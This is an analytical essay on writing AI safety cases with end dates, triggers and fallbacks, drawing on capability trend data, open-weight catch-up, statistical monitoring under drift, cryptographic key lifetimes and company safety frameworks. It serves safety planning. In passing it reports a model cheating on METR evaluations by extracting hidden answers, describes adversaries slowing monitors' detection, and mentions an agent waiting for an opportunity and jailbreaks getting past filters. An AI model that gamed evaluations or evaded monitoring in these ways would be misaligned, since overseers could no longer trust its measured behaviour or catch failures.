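The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. A two-year safety case written in October 2025 that cited the 2.5% as evidence that agents couldn't do this work would still have had most of a year to run. The best score rose about sixteenfold, but it can't keep rising at that rate because the scale ends at 100%, so a doubling time calculated from these results would be misleading.

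The best-known series on AI capability growth comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Since someone who works on these measurements found her one-year forecast out of date within two months, developers should recheck the growth rate in a safety case as often as they retest the model.

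Estimates of a model's time horizon are much less certain than estimates of the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger level were 48 hours and horizons doubled every eight months, the model would be more than two years from the danger level at the low end of that interval and already past it at the high end. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would add or remove nearly ten months in the example.

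Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who set the danger level at 30 minutes and measured a model at 3 would have far less margin than the factor of ten suggests.

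AI capability is also growing faster than the tests that measure it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more. By May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the tasks take humans that long. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The 11-hour figure is hard to defend in a safety case as a limit on the model's ability, because extracting a hidden answer is a skill that an attacker could use.

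Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update, from November 2026, added much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The original plot showed a doubling every four months. Models did worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

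The growth rate may be rising. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A 16-month margin based on the old rate would shrink to eight months, or to between five and twelve months across that range. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

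There is a serious case that these measurements exaggerate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

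I think this evidence is strong against forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams, but much weaker against concerns about hacking. An employer needs work that is right nearly every time and often has to judge it by eye, whereas an attacker can try repeatedly and can tell whether a break-in worked. Hacking therefore resembles the checkable tasks on which models improve fastest, and a developer shouldn't use poor office work as evidence that a model can't attack networks.

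### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when its safety margin runs out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists withdrawal among the abilities a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights, along with detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, and controlling who has access. This permanence is also one of the attractions of open weights, because a company that builds on them knows the supplier can't change or discontinue the model.

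Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in a safety case for open weights. The safety margin has to last as long as anyone might run the model, not just until the next test. If a model is at a quarter of the danger level and better tools improve its performance by 50% every year, it becomes dangerous in under three and a half years. If the gain is instead 50% in the first year and halves each year after that, performance never reaches 2.4 times the original level, and the safety case holds forever. The second forecast assumes that the environment grows calmer. It could well be right, because a fixed set of weights presumably limits what tools can achieve. But the developer would need evidence that the gains are fading, and could not take the model back if they weren't.

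AISI also measured how quickly open models catch up. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that later results for Kimi K3 fit the pattern, with Chinese open models improving but still well behind.

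A closed model's safeguards can keep a capability scarce only until open models catch up. Suppose a company shows that its filters stop nearly all misuse of a new hacking ability. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model with the same ability will be available after about that long, and users can remove its safeguards. The open model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimates a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts.

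### Whether society adapts fast enough

AISI calls the gap a window in which defenders can prepare, and the best counterargument depends on that preparation. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI defended iterative deployment, the release of gradually stronger systems instead of holding back and then releasing a much stronger one. This gives people and institutions time to understand each system, adjust to it and regulate it. If they adjust, the danger of any given capability should fall after release. For example, a model that could break into a quarter of company networks in January would break into fewer in December if the companies had repaired the flaws it exploits.

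*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, carries them out, and measures whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to do this. They argue that the cycle is especially hard to maintain for AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects may be very large, and the path from use to harm is sometimes indirect.

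The argument is sound for a fixed capability, but a forecast of total danger must also include new capabilities. Suppose the first model has a danger of 1 on release, and that every six months a new model comes out and adaptation halves the danger from each existing one.

| Release | Danger left from the first model | Total, if every model starts at 1 | Total, if each starts 50% higher than the last |
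|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4th | 0.13 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 5th | 0.06 | 1.9 | 7.6 |

In both scenarios every model becomes safer from the day of its release, but the total danger levels off in one and keeps growing in the other. Faster adaptation would lower the figures in the last column, but they would still eventually grow by 50% with each release, because the newest model's danger grows at that rate. If attackers abandon old models for new ones, adding the dangers together overstates the total, but the danger still grows as fast as the newest model's.

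OpenAI argues that gradual release is better than a sudden jump, which could be true even if the total danger keeps rising. A developer therefore can't use that argument to justify assuming, in the safety case for its newest model, that the world will be better prepared by the time anyone misuses it.

Even an old model becomes safer only if society adapts to it faster than people learn to elicit more capability from it. If adaptation halves the danger of a given level of performance each year while better tools double the danger the model poses, the overall danger stays the same. Adaptation may also be slow where it depends on many people doing tedious work, such as fixing the thousands of software flaws that AI has found and that remain unrepaired.

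A developer could measure whether defenses are improving faster than the tools its model can use by testing an old model every few months against networks with current software, using the best tools then available. If the model broke into 20% of the networks at launch and 5% a year later, the developer would have evidence that this model's danger is falling. A test that used the tools from launch day would measure only how much the defenders had improved.

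## Statistical guarantees that tolerate change

A developer who can't forecast how an environment will change may still be able to prove something about a system that runs in it. Some statistical methods have guarantees that hold when the environment changes, in one case no matter how large or sudden the change is. These guarantees are narrower than safety, and usually concern an average error rate or the chance of a false alarm.

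### Calibrating on past data

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Suppose the hospital robot predicts how far a person ahead of it will walk in the next second. Its engineers compare 99 past predictions with what people did and sort the errors by size. If they extend each new prediction in both directions by the 90th smallest error, the range will contain the true distance 90% of the time. This is because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the true distance falls outside the range only if that error takes one of the last ten.

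This reasoning requires exchangeable data, meaning that the same observations would be just as likely in any other order. A corridor that gets busier every month breaks that condition. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that deployed language models break it too, because users adapt to earlier replies, the documents a model looks up change, and updates alter the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that, on unchanged tasks, calibration could fail in eight small models when only the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) or the numerical precision of the weights changed. A company that calibrates one version and then serves a cheaper, compressed copy could therefore lose its guarantee as soon as it launches.

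The same kind of calibration can set the threshold for a safety alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model scores an answer for safety as the first model writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. They chose the threshold to limit how often the monitor interrupts safe answers, and it stayed within that limit on both of their sets of harmful conversations. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers in one set, using a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in the other, using a general-purpose model. The method can limit missed detections instead, but either limit depends on the calibration data resembling what users will send later.

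### Ranges that widen after errors

Adaptive conformal inference drops that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate used to set the range at time t, and err_t is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. After T predictions, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

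(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

If α_1 is also 10%, the bound is 181/T, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. It is this loose mainly because it also covers making too few errors. For too many errors, which is what matters for safety, the same proof gives a tighter limit of 21 more than the target rate allows, however long the method runs.

The bound holds for any sequence of events, so it doesn't need a variation budget, as learning algorithms do for low regret. It always holds because the range can widen until it includes every possible outcome. A robot that has to allow for a person being anywhere can only stop, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens.

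The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so errors may cluster, and a calm period can lengthen the worst possible cluster. At launch, the robot could miss at most 23 times in a row before its range covers everything. If it then makes 1,000 predictions without a miss, α_t rises from 10% to 60% and the ranges shrink. If people start to move erratically at that point, the robot could miss 134 times in a row. The overall error rate would still be close to the target, at 134 in 1,134, or 11.8%.

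Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and highlighted four for which fixed calibration clearly failed. The adaptive method stayed near 90% coverage throughout, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A 10% error rate allows 50 misses in each window, and all 50 could fall in the ten weeks of a crash. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one.

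The bound holds even if an attacker watches the ranges and chooses the outcomes. But the method counts every miss equally, so the attacker can time the misses to do the most harm. The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. The robot sees within a second where the person went, but an AI company may never find out what somebody did with a model's answer.

### Giving old data less weight

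Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, keep a guarantee for the next prediction instead of a long-run average. Their method gives recent data more weight when it sets the range, with weights that the engineers fix in advance. For independent observations, the chance that the range contains the truth falls below the target by at most

2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n)

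where w_i is the weight of observation i, and d_i measures how far conditions then differ from conditions now. This measure, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two have no outcomes in common.

Suppose conditions move by 0.0001 with each observation. With 1,000 equally weighted observations, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. If each observation instead counts 1% less than the one after it, coverage falls by at most 2 points, but the range is then based on the equivalent of about 100 observations and will often be wider.

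Tightening the error target from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 100, requires drift to be about 11,000 times slower. If the weights fall too quickly, too little data remains to set a finite range, so each weight has to be at least about 90% of the next for a 10% target and 99.9% for a 0.1% target. With weights at those minimums, the possible loss stays within the target only if conditions move by at most 0.0056 per observation for the 10% target and 0.0000005 for the 0.1% target.

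These are worst cases. Barber and colleagues also prove a version in which only changes in the model's errors count, so repainting a corridor doesn't weaken the guarantee if the robot predicts just as well afterwards. The direction of change also matters. In one of their examples, the ranges miss the outcome too often if outcomes become more variable, and contain it more often than necessary if outcomes become less variable. Ordinary conformal prediction would then err on the safe side as long as the environment grew calmer.

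The guarantee's weak point is that nobody observes d_i directly. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound is very large, and advise using the method where something is already known about the drift. They think a rough idea is enough, such as knowing that conditions change gradually. On Australian electricity data, their weighted ranges stayed near 90% coverage during a long period when ordinary ranges fell far below it. But gradual change is still a forecast, as is the assumption in *CUBICS* that failures are roughly stationary within each kind of situation. Gradual change is a poor forecast against an attacker, because if somebody finds a new kind of jailbreak this morning, today's attacks may have nothing in common with the earlier data. In that case, every d_i is 1 and the guarantee is meaningless.

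### Tests that stay valid however often anyone checks

An operator can monitor a system's failure rate and raise an alarm when it rises, instead of adjusting the system's predictions. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this job because their false-alarm rate applies to a single check. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* in which a test set to a 10% false-alarm rate soon exceeded that rate when they repeated it as data came in.

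Their own method computes an upper limit on the model's risk at launch and a lower limit on its average risk since then. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below, say, 5%, even if someone checks after every use. The test requires independent cases, a cap on the loss from any one case, and true labels for at least some cases, though these may arrive late. The environment can change over time, and the test ignores harmless changes. In one experiment, shifting images of handwritten digits sideways looked trivial to people but harmed the model more than the other distortions.

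A betting example shows how an operator can check repeatedly for change and still limit the chance of a false alarm. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a related family of tests.

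The same bet shows how long detection takes. Suppose a system normally fails once in 10,000 uses, and the rate doubles. The best bet doubles the gambler's money at each failure and loses about 0.01% of it at each success. At the new failure rate, the logarithm of the money grows per use by an average of

0.0002 × ln 2 − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000386

Turning $1 into $20 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 78,000 uses to sound. About 16 failures happen in that time, compared with 8 at the old rate. This is a best case, because the gambler knows both rates and begins betting when the change happens. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that no test with the same false-alarm limit can be faster on average when the uses are independent and identically distributed.

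| Rise in failures per 10,000 uses | Uses before the alarm, at best | Failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 1.5 | 277,000 | 42 |
| From 1 to 2 | 78,000 | 16 |
| From 1 to 10 | 2,100 | 2 |

Real tests take longer, partly because the operator also has to measure the launch rate. With 1,000 labelled launch cases, the upper limit in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. That margin is adequate for an image classifier that often errs, but it is 250 times the failure rate in this example.

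A long calm period causes delay here too, because the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the failure rate doubles after a quiet year, the average takes another full year to rise by 50%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then concerns the average time between false alarms, which is at least 20 days with a new test every day at the 5% level. Setting each test to 0.1% raises that minimum to 1,000 days, but a test that starts on the day of the change then takes about 180,000 uses to detect a doubling.

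### Monitoring language models and agents

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for expensive human labels by having an AI model label most cases and using a few human labels to correct its bias. They tested this on a small question-answering model whose questions became harder at step 200. The model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 with human labels alone. Between step 280 and the alarm, the model answered about 3,500 questions, at 16 per step. The default setting allows a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

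If an AI judge does the grading, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed rather than the system. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a test that uses human labels to identify which one changed. WATCH separates causes in another way and adapts to mild changes without raising an alarm. In a hospital that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, WATCH could adjust to somewhat younger patients but would raise an alarm if a new microbe made the same kind of patient sicker than before. Earlier versions of the WATCH paper left a key assumption out of the theory. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the omission and report that the experiments are unaffected.

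An alarm doesn't restore the failed guarantee. Xie notes that operators may have to suspend the old calibration and build a new one from data gathered under the new conditions. During that time they have the least evidence about the system.

Attackers weaken these tests more than ordinary drift does. The limit on false alarms still holds, but it only protects the operator from needless interruptions and doesn't limit the harm done before a true alarm. Detection delay normally grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an adversary who knows the false-alarm setting can make the delay grow in direct proportion to that time. For groups of AI agents, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) finds that a monitor with a fixed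 baseline flags legitimate learning, while one that updates its baseline can miss an adversary who changes slowly.

### Harms too rare or too grave to count

Detecting a doubled failure rate requires about 16 failures, however rare they are, because rarer failures just take longer to accumulate. Statistical monitoring therefore suits harms that an operator can tolerate about 16 times and will recognize each time, such as a late medicine delivery or a wrong answer that a user can correct.

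The operator also needs enough use and enough labels. A model that receives a million requests a day answers 78,000 in under two hours. If graders check only 1% of the answers, the same detection takes about eight days, and roughly 1,550 failures happen before the alarm. The hospital robot, at 36,000 trips a year, would need more than two years.

By this calculation, if a catastrophe has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, detecting a doubling of that probability would take about 78 million years and 16 catastrophes. A thousandfold increase would still take about 5,000 years to detect. No statistical test can avoid such delays, because Agrawal and colleagues' lower bound applies to every test.

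Operators can instead count a more frequent event that has to come before the catastrophe. If an attacker can't get dangerous help without first getting past a filter, operators can monitor how often people get past it. This gives useful warning only while the link between the two events stays the same. The debate-trained research agent, for example, could become more dangerous while its error rate did not change. An agent that waited for one good opportunity might make no earlier errors to count.

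This approach is unsuitable for harms where a single failure is unacceptable, even if their warning signs are common. Evidence that these harms won't happen has to come from limits on what a failure can do, such as restricted access or a motor too weak to injure anyone. Monitoring can then check that those limits are still in place.

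## Writing safety claims with time limits and withdrawal conditions

A developer who can't limit the harm from a failure has to make a safety claim about a deployment environment that may get worse. The claim can still be sound if it has an end date, stated conditions, and a plan for what the developer will do when a condition no longer holds.

### One claim rewritten

Hardly any observation short of a disaster would clearly contradict the undated claim "our assistant's safeguards prevent people from using it to develop biological weapons". The following version can expire, and is written for an invented assistant that launches on 1 January 2027.

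| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 4.1 with filter 12, running only on the developer's servers |
| Permitted uses | Chat and web search through ordinary accounts, with no fine-tuning and no tools that run code |
| Attacker's resources | One skilled person with several accounts and any public tool, but no stolen weights and no help from staff |
| Claim | This attacker needs at least 20 hours of work, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for biology |
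| Assumed rate of change | The attack took 100 hours at launch, and the time halves no faster than every four months |
| End date | 1 August 2027 |
| Triggers | The measured time falls to about 28 hours, somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, or the version or permitted uses change |
| Response time | Two months to build, test and release a better filter |
| Fallback | A switch, tested before launch, that blocks all biology questions above school level |

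The 20 hours would come from a risk estimate like the uplift calculation for misuse, in which longer delays make more people give up. A full safety case would also need a similar claim about the number of attempts, with its own growth rate and triggers.

The fallback has to be something the developer can do without anyone else's cooperation. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for responding when a released model proves dangerous, describes measures that range from restricting particular users or features to shutting the model down, but none of them works once the weights have been published.

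### Calculating the margin

The end date and the 28-hour trigger both follow from the other numbers. The margin, here the time until an attack costs only the minimum, comes from the same kind of formula as for growing capability:

margin = halving time × log₂ (cost today / minimum cost) = 4 × log₂ (100/20) ≈ 9.3 months

The developer needs two of those months to respond, which leaves 7.3 months, or until about 10 August. Rounding down gives 1 August. If a new test measures 60 hours instead of the forecast 30, the same formula gives a margin of 6.3 months. After again reserving two months to respond, the developer can renew the claim for 4.3 months.

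The trigger has to leave room for the response as well:

latest trigger = minimum cost × 2^(response time / halving time) = 20 × 2^(2/4) ≈ 28 hours

This trigger is safe only while the assumed rate holds. It would no longer be safe if the cost started to halve every month, perhaps because attackers got a better model.

| Time since the trigger | Cost if it halves every four months | Cost if it halves every month |
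|---|---|---|
| None | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| One month | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| Two months | 20 hours | 7 hours |

At the faster rate, the attack takes fewer hours than the minimum after only two weeks, and about a third of the minimum by the time the new filter is ready. A safe trigger would have been 80 hours. If the faster decline began at launch, the time needed for the attack would fall to 80 hours in ten days.

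The developer could add a trigger for the rate. At the assumed rate, the time required should be about 84 hours after one month, so a measurement of 50 would show that the forecast had failed, even though 50 is well above 28. But this earlier warning doesn't help enough if the new filter still takes two months, because the time required will have fallen to 12.5 hours when the filter arrives.

The switch that blocks biology questions solves most of the problem, because it can work within a day while engineers build the filter. The time between tests now matters more than the response time, and the formula should include both:

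latest trigger = minimum cost × 2^((time between tests + response time) / halving time)

With weekly tests and a one-day response, the developer will use the switch at most eight days after the required time falls below 28 hours. Even if the required time halves every month, it will still be about 24 hours at that point. The 28-hour trigger is now safe for any halving time of 16 days or more.

This arithmetic doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that somebody posts online overnight, which can cut the time everyone else needs for a jailbreak from 100 hours to minutes, so publication is a separate trigger. After publication, the developer has only as long to respond as attackers need to turn answers into harm. The one-month response in the misuse safety case relied on that same delay.

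### Cryptographic lifetimes

Cryptographers have made dated claims about attackers for decades. An encryption key is a secret number, and an attacker can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used this fact to work out how long a key would have to be in any future year. They took the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard from 1977, as adequate in 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a given sum could buy would double every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. The key length needed in year y is then

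56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits

or 79 bits in 2012. For methods such as RSA, which rely on a mathematical problem that has shortcuts, they also assumed that the shortcuts would become twice as effective every 18 months. Their environment never grows calmer, but it does get worse at a steady rate.

NIST similarly sets end dates for cryptography. It accepts keys with 112 bits of strength, roughly that of a 2,048-bit RSA key, through 2030 and asks for at least 128 bits after that. In November 2024, it published a draft plan to retire RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because a large quantum computer could break both. Under the plan, NIST would discourage the 112-bit versions after 2030 and forbid both methods at any key length after 2035.

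Confidential data needs an even earlier deadline, because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the time the data must stay secret to the time needed to replace the encryption. If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption takes five, the hospital must start 15 years before anyone can break the old method.

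On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had independently found flaws in cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone found them. The companies said that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their schedules for replacing their own cryptography, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish their critical systems sooner.

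A schedule with only dates would not have produced that change. Key-length forecasts allow for steady progress, but a mathematical discovery can remove years of margin at once. The announcement doesn't show that 2030 and 2035 were bad choices on the evidence available in 2024. The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell how much margin any particular one has lost. But two organizations that knew the details abandoned their own timetables, which is good evidence that a timetable should include conditions for changing it.

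The wording of a trigger would have mattered too. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank that had promised to act on "a published attack against an algorithm we use" would still be waiting, because the companies are keeping their methods secret. A bank that had chosen "an official finding of an immediate threat" would also be waiting, but "official advice to migrate sooner" would have prompted it to act.

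### Indicators and dynamic safety cases

Safety engineers usually detect a failing claim with a safety performance indicator. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) define an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of use over which engineers measure the metric. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along the runway. The indicator might allow one sideways overrun in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of those operations take place at dusk on a wet runway, the indicator for those conditions allows one overrun in 100,000.

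Overruns are so rare that counting them takes too long to reveal a change in risk, so Denney and Pai also define indicators for the precautions that prevent them. One indicator counts how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should. Engineers can check these indicators much sooner, then use a model of the whole system to see how much a weaker precaution raises the risk of an overrun.

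A dynamic safety case links each indicator to the part of the argument it supports, so engineers know which claims to revise when an indicator passes its threshold. Denney and Pai also recalculate the risk, because engineers can know that part of an argument has failed without knowing how dangerous the system has become.

A calm record can itself make a system less safe. An airport might let aircraft stray a little farther from the centre line in good weather, to get more of them through. No accident follows, so the operators relax something else. In this process, called practical drift, small trade-offs use up the safety margin, and the loss is hard to see because there are no incidents. Testing less often because the record is calm would make the drift even harder to notice.

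*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to update confidence in a claim from new measurements, using a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If engineers simply added new results to those totals, ten misses in a row would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. The method instead divides operation into short windows, reducing confidence as soon as a window contains violations and raising it gradually after windows without them. This is reasonable for cones, but it would be risky for a filter under attack, because a run of windows without violations may only mean that attackers are still learning.

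Under UL 4600, a claim no longer holds once its indicator passes the threshold. A self-driving car also needs a safe response when that happens. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) requires any safety argument about automated vehicles to be updated after deployment. Its worked example covers what a vehicle does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A language model can't pull over as a car can, so its developer has to provide the fallback from outside the model.

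### Legal and company rules

AI developers now have some duties to update their safety documents. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to check at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

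The regular reassessment is valuable because it happens even when the developer has changed nothing. But six months is a long time if attackers improve faster than expected. In the example above, the attack would take 35 hours after six months at the assumed rate, and less than two if the time required halved every month. The duties that Blockport describes also concern the report, and revising a report doesn't by itself oblige a company to restrict the model.

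California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and to explain material changes. Many companies had adopted such frameworks before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies twelve companies with published policies and compares their conditions for halting development or deployment and their testing schedules.

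OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers European and Californian legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own rules. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and senior management, overseen by a board committee, can reject the recommendation.

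eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers the original version of that framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

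Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the proposal is a direction for future work and not yet a rule with an expiry date.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring raising a concern. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Neither figure includes the time staff take to decide whether to give that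 instruction, which could easily be longer than the other two together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the models stay unreleased if nobody produces new evidence. But outsiders can check when the pause should end only if "improve" is tied to a number, such as the hours of expert work needed to get past the filters.

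A model can also be withdrawn after launch. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. After bringing the model back, Anthropic explained that it had set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so the filters block more requests that merely look risky. This stops more attacks but also more harmless work. A developer can make the same adjustment as a mild fallback, long before shutting a model down.

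Whether a jailbreak justifies such a step depends on how serious it is. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. It scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The combined score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

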